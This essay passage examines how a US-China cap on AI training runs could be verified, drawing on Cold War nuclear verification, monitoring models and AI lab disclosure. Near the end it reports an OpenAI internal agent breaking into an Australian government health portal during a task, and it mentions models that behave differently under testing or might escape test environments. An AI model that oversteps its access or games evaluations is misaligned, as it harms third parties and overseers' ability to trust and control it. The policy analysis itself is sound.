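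The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, took up the offer. On 22 May 1986 in Moscow, its negotiator, Cochran, proposed a joint project to verify a nuclear test ban, and the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement within a week. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 km from the test site (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*).

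Some Soviet leaders disliked the idea of opening up without getting anything in return, and *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports strong opposition in the Politburo. In Washington, the first recordings helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote that August for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own. The measure did not become law.

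Both governments restricted the project. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test and sealed the instruments. The stations were off about half the time in the following weeks. The Reagan administration limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days in the United States, and would not let them see the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. The seismologists refused these conditions, and the two teams chose the sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps.

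The NRDC had shown that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its territory, but using them to measure a Soviet bomb required the two governments to get involved.

### How big was the explosion?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were obeying it, but neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure the size of a test explosion.

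The usual method was to record the seismic waves at stations around the world, work out the explosion's magnitude, and convert this into a yield with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site.

The correction matters because hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves and the colder rock under Kazakhstan does not. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger than an American test of the same size. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the formula for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

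van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, found that the US government had used only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. On that basis, it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. The method also had a random error of about a factor of 2, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

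The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. The speed of the shock wave gives the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, though only for large tests in familiar kinds of rock. The distance between the cable and the bomb also has to be right, because a one-metre mistake changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

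In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while specialists from the other measured it. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. *The Politics of Verification* cites press reports that CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty. The Soviet news agency said that distant seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Both readings were within the expected error, and the American negotiator said the test was clearly under the limit. The White House still concluded that the two experiments showed CORRTEX worked (Reagan Library, 1988).

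In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that provided for both methods, and the treaty came into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with making ratification possible. But the treaty came too late to be of much use, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

van der Vink and Paine think that the measuring problem was largely an excuse. The Reagan and Bush administrations did not want a complete test ban, and arguing about CORRTEX used up time. CORRTEX was no help in finding secret tests, since someone has to drill the hole beforehand. Paine worked for the NRDC, which wanted a complete ban, but a former Reagan official also wrote that some people in the government valued CORRTEX for this reason. An AI agreement could get stuck in the same way if the agencies that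 judged the meters did not want a cap.

The experiment brought the weapons designers together. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures.

The seismologists also reduced random error in a way that AI inspectors could copy. If n independent methods each have an error of a factor of K, combining them reduces the error to a factor of K^(1/√n). Combining two methods that each have an error of a factor of 2 reduces it to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. Even with three such methods, country B could not reliably tell a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations from a legal one of 10^26.

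### A warhead off Yalta

On 5 July 1989, the NRDC took a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. The Soviet government wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US government said that nobody could verify such limits, and the US Navy refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships or reveal which ones carried nuclear weapons. Velikhov and the NRDC hoped that the demonstration aboard the Slava would break the deadlock. Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb, objected to lending them a real warhead.

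*The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that the Americans put their detector on top of the missile launcher and picked up gamma rays from both uranium and plutonium in about ten minutes. A Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead at distances of up to 76 metres. Another Soviet team, on a passing ship, detected nothing. The warhead was easier to detect than most would be, because it was above deck in an unshielded launcher.

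The American scientists concluded that their measurements had not revealed any sensitive design information. But they learned more than whether a warhead was there, because the gamma rays also showed that the uranium was highly enriched, that some of it had been in a reactor, and that there was almost no heavy metal between it and the detector.

The experiment had answered the technical objection, but the US Navy still had a political one and did not offer one of its own ships in return. In 1991 the two countries exchanged declarations about their nuclear cruise missiles at sea, without inspections to verify them.

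### After the Soviet collapse

The weapons scientists who had met during the testing experiments kept in touch. In 1990 Mikhailov invited some visiting Americans to Sarov, the secret city where the Soviet Union had designed its first atomic bomb. The directors of Russia's two weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts in February 1992, and the Americans returned the visit barely two weeks later, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

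By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Russian laboratories were desperately short of money. Both governments worried that thieves might take nuclear material or that unpaid scientists might sell their skills. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, later edited a history of the exchanges called *Doomed to Cooperate*. Hecker (2017) recalls Lev Ryabev, a former Soviet atomic minister, saying that the two countries' scientists "were doomed to work together."

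The collaboration began with basic physics and grew to include the security of nuclear material. The Soviet Union had relied heavily on guards and closed cities, and its plants often had poor records of how much material they held. American laboratories helped install radiation detectors, locks and computerised inventories, mostly with money from the US government. Russia ended most of this work in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea damaged relations.

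Hecker thought that the two countries' scientists worked as peers. This is believable in terms of expertise, since the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. But the United States was paying to improve security at Russian sites, and it could do so partly because Russia was in crisis. China is not in a similar crisis, and neither it nor the United States is likely to let the other pay for security at its AI laboratories.

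### A machine that answers yes or no

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how international inspectors could check plutonium from dismantled weapons. An ordinary detector would have shown the inspectors classified details, much as the detector on the Slava had shown more than whether there was a warhead. The engineers solved this with an information barrier, which lets a machine make a secret measurement but show only whether the object passes.

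*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how such a system works. A closed container goes into a shielded chamber with neutron and gamma-ray detectors. A simple computer checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold. The inspector sees only a yes or no for each question. The computer has no hard drive, and if anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power and erases the data.

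The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it and measure the same container again, they could find the mass by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten answers would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range.

The harder problem is giving inspectors reason to trust the machine. Inspectors normally test a detector on a sample whose contents they know, but here they could not examine the secret samples that most resembled what they had come to measure. They had to use unclassified samples, which might behave differently, and could check the machine on these in an open mode that showed all the data. But two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secret mode, and the engineers lost a lot of time because the machine was designed not to show what was wrong. Giving the host a private display of error codes might help,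 but inspectors would need to be sure that the host could not use it to tamper with the results.

*The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over six years. The partners also drafted a model legal agreement. In 2002, the American and Russian governments declared the project a success and said the next step was for each country to negotiate with the IAEA, but they never did. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports that the problem of proving the equipment genuine to every party was still unresolved.

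An AI version of the barrier could read a data centre's power meters and network records, and show a green light if no training run had exceeded 10^26 operations. Country B would learn nothing else about the model. But B would have to trust the machine for months, whereas measuring a container takes only a few minutes. Like managed access, the barrier also works only for narrow questions, so it could not determine whether a model was dangerous.

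### The exchange with China

American contacts with Chinese weapons scientists began in the late 1970s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how much the Chinese were willing to show. In 1990 they took five Americans to their nuclear test site at Lop Nur, although they knew three of them worked with American intelligence. What visitors learned about the rock and tunnels there later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). When Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

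Before Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in 1994, a Chinese physicist advised him that he could deal directly with the laboratory if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the defence bureaucracy in Beijing if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two. The laboratory's director could approve visits from foreign scientists himself, but needed permission from above if foreign officials were involved.

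The American laboratories had less freedom. Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw the exchange and restricted it to subjects such as nuclear security and export controls. Hecker had wanted to start with basic science to build trust, and thought he lost the close ties he had made with the weapons designers because of the restrictions. Joint projects began in 1997. The following June, the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for protecting nuclear material.

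Even good personal relations had limits. While Hecker's group was visiting the laboratory in October 1994, scientists from there exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur without the visitors' knowledge.

The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about American warheads. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought it had probably used the information to guide its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel also asked the government to assess the value of the scientific contacts before giving them up. Nobody proved that secrets had leaked through the exchange. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says the exchange had elaborate controls from the beginning. Both that paper and Hecker's account come from people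 at the laboratories under suspicion, but oversight by six government bodies makes the claim plausible.

Hecker tried to restart the exchange in 2004. A Chinese general wanted the US government to state in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. American officials were willing to say it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, because the Cox Report still influenced the Bush administration. China's civilian nuclear institutes kept working with the Americans, but its weapons laboratory mostly stayed out.

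### AI researchers who already meet

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began bringing Chinese and Western scientists together in October 2023, resemble the Pugwash conferences. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for limits on AI that countries could verify. Company staff have also joined international exchanges. At a conference in Singapore in April 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with academics from several countries, including China, on a list of priorities for safety research.

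Government institutes have found this harder. Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 without China. The following February, a group of Chinese institutions presented itself as China's counterpart to these institutes. The Institute for Progress now recommends that national AI institutes work together on ways to verify agreements. It also wants American agencies and companies to form a consortium to set up shared test equipment and build a fully verifiable data centre.

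Private companies have started some of this work. Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes a pilot system that reruns parts of a computing job on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has government-funded specialists trying to defeat its monitoring equipment, and they publish their results even when the equipment fails. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. The point of that experiment was for rivals to test equipment together, but neither project has a Chinese partner working alongside the Americans.

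American experts disagree about how far such contacts could go. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (October 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported on a discussion in Washington. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings, another think tank, thought the two sides could begin by discussing public information about AI incidents, but that approval from Beijing was important. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think AI was ready for arms control, partly because negotiators lacked the necessary data.

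Joint experiments could supply some of that data. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each did a training run of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the example cap, while engineers from the other country tried to measure it. Each run would take about 29,000 chip-days on H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, not much more than the NRDC raised in 1986.

### Would a state project let its scientists talk?

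Nuclear scientists needed their governments because only governments had bombs. The NRDC could not measure a Soviet test until the Soviet military allowed it, and it could never have arranged an American one. This dependence is the best argument for contacts between state laboratories, but the argument is weaker for AI because private companies own the models and data centres that a joint experiment would need. The companies could let a rival's engineers take measurements on these systems without first becoming part of the government.

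Private contacts would still need government permission. The NRDC had to get an American export licence for its equipment, and visas restricted its Soviet partners' work in the United States. An AI company that showed its data centre to Chinese engineers would probably face similar questions about exports and security. Many of the Chinese scientists who attend these meetings work at state universities, as Velikhov worked for a state academy. Such contacts are therefore only partly private, but a government can allow them without committing itself to anything, and can disown them if they go badly.

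Nationalization would probably end many of these contacts. An AI researcher who now needs an employer's approval to attend a conference in Shanghai would need the government's approval, and much of the research might be classified. A leak would also become a scandal about the government's own laboratory, as one did at Los Alamos. American officials might then treat years of useful exchanges as a mistake, and later administrations might find them difficult to defend.

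A government could reopen some contacts if it had a good reason. The Soviet leadership overruled Khariton because Gorbachev wanted arms control, and the weapons laboratories then moved quickly. Two state AI programs whose leaders both wanted an agreement could share things that no company would be allowed to show. But most of the laboratory exchanges depended on leaders who wanted an agreement, and under less interested leaders the same laboratories stopped talking or never got beyond a prototype.

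A separate verification laboratory, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an American project, could keep talking to foreigners while the main project stayed secret. China's weapons laboratory had a small group like this. The laboratory's former director told Hecker that about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related subjects. He was more interested in cooperating on basic science, because the laboratory's main job was looking after nuclear weapons. The staff of an AI verification laboratory might likewise get on well with foreign colleagues but have little influence over the people training the models.

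## Whether state ownership makes a promise believable

Even if American and Chinese engineers built a meter that both governments trusted, each government would still have to believe the other's promise. Country B could doubt country A's promise because A might be unable or unwilling to keep it, or because B could not tell whether A was keeping it. Taking over its AI companies might make the promise easier for A to keep, though by less than it first appears, and would probably make it harder for B to see what A was doing.

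### What a leader loses by breaking a promise

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon described audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and then back down. A leader who could lose office by backing down is less likely to be bluffing, so a rival has more reason to believe the threat. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A president who announces on television a cap on training runs and signs a law with heavy penalties has tied their hands, because they suffer the consequences only if they break the promise. A president who spends $10 billion on monitoring equipment before the talks has sunk a cost, because the money is gone either way. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes it harder for them to back out of a crisis.

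The argument is weaker when a president promises restraint to a rival. Voters who would punish a president for backing down to China might not mind if the president broke the promise by training a better model than China's.

State ownership would at least stop country A's president from blaming a company for a breach. But voters can punish only the breaches they hear about, and governments have kept weapons programs secret for a decade or more.

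Researchers disagree about whether democracies can bind themselves better than dictatorships. Fearon suggested that they might, because voters can remove a leader. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president could reduce the disapproval by citing new information. A president who wanted to exceed a cap could cite secret intelligence about China that voters could not check.

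Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most dictators also answer to somebody, usually party or military elites who could remove them. This is less true of rulers who have concentrated power in their own hands. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so fewer people may now be able to hold Xi Jinping to a promise.

There is some evidence that democracies keep agreements better. In a 2009 study of military alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that dictatorships were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader with different supporters took over, but they did not find this effect in democracies. However, the United States and China have far fewer common interests than allies usually do.

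### Three American withdrawals

The United States has left several security agreements since 2001, and none of these withdrawals happened because Washington could not control a private company. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Thirty-two members of the House sued over the withdrawal, but a judge dismissed the case. Congress had stopped President Reagan from acting on his new reading of the treaty, but it did not stop Bush from leaving it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by the START II nuclear treaty.

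The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was even easier to leave. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen." President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits.

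Obama could suspend many of the sanctions on his own authority, so he was able to carry out America's side of the deal quickly. Trump could reverse the suspensions just as quickly because they depended only on the president. A president would have similar power over a federal AI laboratory, and could order it to obey a cap one year and ignore the cap the next.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after publicly accusing Russia since 2014 of violating it. Withdrawal was defensible if the accusation was true, since an agreement that nobody enforces is worth little. But 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range that the treaty had banned. Congress had already funded research on such a missile, and the treaty allowed that research.

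Other countries leave agreements too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* also lists the Open Skies Treaty and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty as abandoned. Russia formally left both, though the United States had left Open Skies first.

After leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, the United States took about two years to put its first new interceptor into a silo in Alaska. Withdrawal from an AI agreement could do damage much sooner. A country that left an agreement capping training runs at 10^26 operations could complete a forbidden run in two days at a site like Colossus 2, so a notice period would give B little protection by itself. A's promise would be more believable if A took physical steps that would take months to undo, such as dividing its chips into the isolated groups that Scher and Thiergart propose. A government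 could do this whether or not it owned the chips.

Private ownership might slow a reversal down. If Congress capped the companies' training runs by law, the cap would remain law after a president left the treaty, and the president would have to either persuade Congress to repeal it or visibly stop enforcing it. But a president could privately tell a federal laboratory to resume training. Congress could write the law to cover federal laboratories too, but it would have to find out whether they were obeying it.

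Companies would also lobby to end the cap, since they could make money by exceeding it. Business does not always get its way in such decisions. Boeing, for example, lost an agreed sale of 80 airliners to Iran Air when Trump left the nuclear deal. But a president who already wanted to leave an AI agreement would find the companies' support useful. Nationalization would remove this lobby, though the project's own managers might press for the same thing.

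A change of government can make an agreement possible as well as end one. Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can enable rivals to make arms control deals, according to New Books Network. A new leader may offer what the last one refused, but B would have to remember that this leader will also be replaced.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could restrain a country that thinks its survival is at stake. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it. If American leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build it, and a public promise is unlikely to stop them. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building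 it was below 10%. Inspections might lower their estimate, but a speech in Beijing would do little to change it.

### A minimum and a maximum for monitoring

Inspections also create risks for the country that admits them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically, with one country that can secretly arm and another that can monitor it and respond. In the model, a deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

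In the version below, A is the country that might do a forbidden training run, and B is the country that monitors A. Coe and Vaynman label them the other way round and use slightly different notation. "Conflict" means any damaging response by B, including sabotage, an arms race or war. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Total value that A and B can share if they avoid conflict and arming | 100 |
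| δ | How much a benefit in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| k | What one attempt to cheat costs A | 3 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds within a period | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that B detects an attempt in that period | 0.1 without A's help |
| W_c | A's payoff from conflict if it has kept B out | 45 |
| W_n | A's payoff from conflict after it has cheated successfully | 80 |
| W_o | A's payoff from conflict after letting B in | 45 or less |
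| U | B's payoff from conflict after monitoring A | 45 or more |

Under the condition in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's paper, these numbers lead to an arms race if the two countries have no deal. Each country then gets 45, and the race wastes the other 10.

To deter A from cheating, the deal has to satisfy

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (T − W_o − U) ≥ δλ(W_n − W_o) − k.

The right side is A's expected net gain from an attempt to cheat. The square brackets on the left give the chance that the attempt ends the deal, either because it succeeds and everyone finds out or because it fails and B detects it. The round brackets give the value that the deal saves by preventing conflict. Better detection raises the left side, so this condition sets a minimum for τ. Without A's help, B has a 10% chance of detecting an attempt, which is below that minimum, so A would have to be more transparent.

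To keep B from exploiting what it learns, the deal also has to satisfy

U ≤ T − [λW_n + (1 − λ)W_c − k/δ].

The term in square brackets is what A could expect if it shut the inspectors out and openly started a forbidden project, about 48.7. A must get at least that much from the deal, and B must get at least U, its payoff from conflict, or one of them will leave. The two shares can total at most 100, so U cannot exceed 51.3. It starts at 45, so inspections can raise it by at most 6.3.

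Suppose the inspections reveal little else, so each extra 10 percentage points of detection gives B 1 unit more in a conflict and A 1 unit less. The two countries can then choose any τ between about 24% and about 73%.

Now suppose the same inspections also reveal military secrets, and each extra 10 points of monitoring gives B 3 units and takes 3 from A. The minimum rises to about 53% and the maximum falls to about 31%, so no level of monitoring satisfies both countries, even though a deal would still let them avoid an arms race.

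Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. By 1996 it had suspended its programs to make weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow him. Because the inspectors could not see enough, they could not reassure Washington that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman also describe how Britain resisted inspections between the world wars to hide how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count.

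In this model, a strong temptation to cheat cannot rule out a deal by itself, though Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it made an AI treaty hopeless. If monitoring gave B no advantage in a conflict, A could accept as much of it as B needed. That condition is doubtful for AI, because B would gain a large advantage immediately if its inspectors copied a model's weights or learned a better training method.

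The model leaves out two problems that matter for AI. In the model, B sometimes misses cheating but never gets a false alarm, whereas an inspector at a real data centre could easily mistake a permitted job for a forbidden one. A is also a single decision-maker, so no company can break the cap against its government's wishes. This assumption would be more realistic for a country with one national project.

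### How state ownership would move the two limits

A state project would probably raise the minimum. It could put all of A's chips into a forbidden run, so an attempt would be more likely to succeed before B noticed. A government could also use the result directly for military purposes, which might make cheating more valuable to it than to a company. If successful cheating were worth 85 instead of 80 in the example where inspections reveal little, the minimum would rise from 24% to 41%. The maximum would fall from 73% to 63%, because A would also have more to gain from leaving the deal. But a government might seize a successful private model anyway, so private ownership might not reduce the value of cheating much.

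How much inspection a country will accept depends on what else inspectors would find. Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary countries. In one, the press is free and the relevant sites belong to civilian companies with no role in security. In the other, the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspections are much riskier for the second country because they could reveal the state of its forces, corruption or splits within the army. This suggests that nationalization would make inspections less acceptable, but the countries differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership.

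The secrets kept at a site probably matter more than who owns it. A private data centre where intelligence agencies also run classified work could be more sensitive than a civilian government laboratory that only trains models. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument about military integration. A government could therefore nationalize frontier AI without lowering the maximum much, if it kept the project out of the defence ministry and trained its military systems elsewhere. The main American proposals for a national project are meant to improve security or beat China, goals that favour integrating the project with the military.

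### Sabotage as a deterrent

B might respond to a national project before there was any deal to monitor. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country that tried to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. A rival might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs with cyberattacks, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this threat already existed, and that governments should make it more stable by telling one another what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected China to notice and retaliate.

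Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about the project but worry more about war. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have to stop the project before it was finished, and they might gamble that a limited attack would not start a nuclear war. A country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, thought they could win the race, or did not know about the project, and a project that large is unlikely to stay secret.

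Past cases suggest that sabotage mostly delays a programme. Around 2009, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them and carried on. Natanz was a state plant under IAEA inspection, but accepting inspectors did not protect it. A government that expected such attacks would be more reluctant to let a rival's engineers study the layout of its data centres.

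Sabotage could also make inspections easier to accept. If B can already find A's largest data centres and cut off their power, an inspection adds little to B's ability to attack them. In the model, U would start high but rise slowly as monitoring improved. This applies only to information about where the sites are and how they work, since B cannot see a model's weights from a satellite.

The threat of sabotage does not depend on who owns the data centres, and B might attack a private company that seemed close to superintelligence. But if A created a national project, B would probably notice the large budget, the secrecy and the merger of rival companies, and might reasonably conclude that A was trying to win. A could weaken that impression by offering inspections when it announced the project. If A waited until the project was built, B might already have started its own.

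### How Washington and Beijing read each other's labs

The United States and China each already suspect that the other's private labs work for the state, even without a national project. Besides Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, The Cairo Review cited a former NSA director who joined OpenAI's board and President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers. Heads of American labs have also compared AI's dangers with those of nuclear weapons. An official in Beijing who assumes that the labs and the government work closely together can take this as a statement of what the American state intends. The essay predicted that Chinese officials would see the restriction on Fable 5 the same way, rather than mainly as a dispute about safety.

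In a September essay, Dario Amodei argued that the United States should keep restricting chip sales to China while seeking its cooperation on a slowdown. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the proposals a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models.

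The Cairo Review describes each side's reading as partly true but incomplete, and identifies the greatest danger as both sides mistaking limited state control for full militarization. The evidence for this is fairly thin. It is mostly one essay's account of what Chinese and American analysts think, plus public statements that both governments had reasons to exaggerate. Nobody outside the two leaderships knows what they privately believe about each other's labs.

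Nationalization would end some of this confusion by confirming B's suspicion that A's government controlled the developer. The Cairo Review predicted that such fears would push both governments to bring their labs closer to the state, making the fears more accurate. Officials could instead try to correct the misreading while the labs were still private, for instance by publishing what each lab does for the armed forces.

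### What private labs have disclosed

Private companies have not been very open either. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which included training data on internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

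Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

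A committee of the British House of Commons then asked to see the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A company that would not show the evidence to legislators in a friendly country would be very unlikely to volunteer it to Chinese inspectors.

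An earlier pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, led to fewer redactions. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except where it stated otherwise. The later study examined how Anthropic was improving its models so quickly, which is very valuable information to its competitors. This looks like a commercial form of the transparency–security trade-off, with rival developers in place of military adversaries.

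Anthropic let METR publish criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A rival might give some weight to an evaluator that was willing to disagree publicly with the company it was reviewing, but would still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that the rival could not see.

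Outside testers do not always get the access they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not check the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released model was safe.

OpenAI was also slow to report a serious incident. On 19 June an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. They told the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after recording it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the warning went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

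The Australian government also lost time. Its staff first noticed the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The detailed timeline became public only because a senator requested the documents and the government released them to parliament.

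A delay of 83 days would be far too long for an agreement between rivals. A company that did not know for weeks what its own agent had done could exceed a cap without noticing. This is a good argument for strict reporting laws, and some would take it as an argument for state control.

A state project might have reported the breach even later, or not at all. If an agent run by the US government had broken into an ally's computers, reporting it would have meant admitting to a government intrusion, and officials could have classified the episode instead. OpenAI had commercial reasons to stay quiet, but it could not stop Australia from publishing the emails or make the US government defend it.

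Disclosure matters even more if an agreement depends on what AI can do. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and pause particular kinds of development when those signs appear. One proposed sign is rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself. METR was studying something very similar at Anthropic, and most of its best evidence is still secret. Congress could require companies to give such figures to a small group of inspectors from both countries, under rules that kept the figures from competitors. If the US government owned the project, it would have to agree to hand over the same figures about its own most valuable technology.
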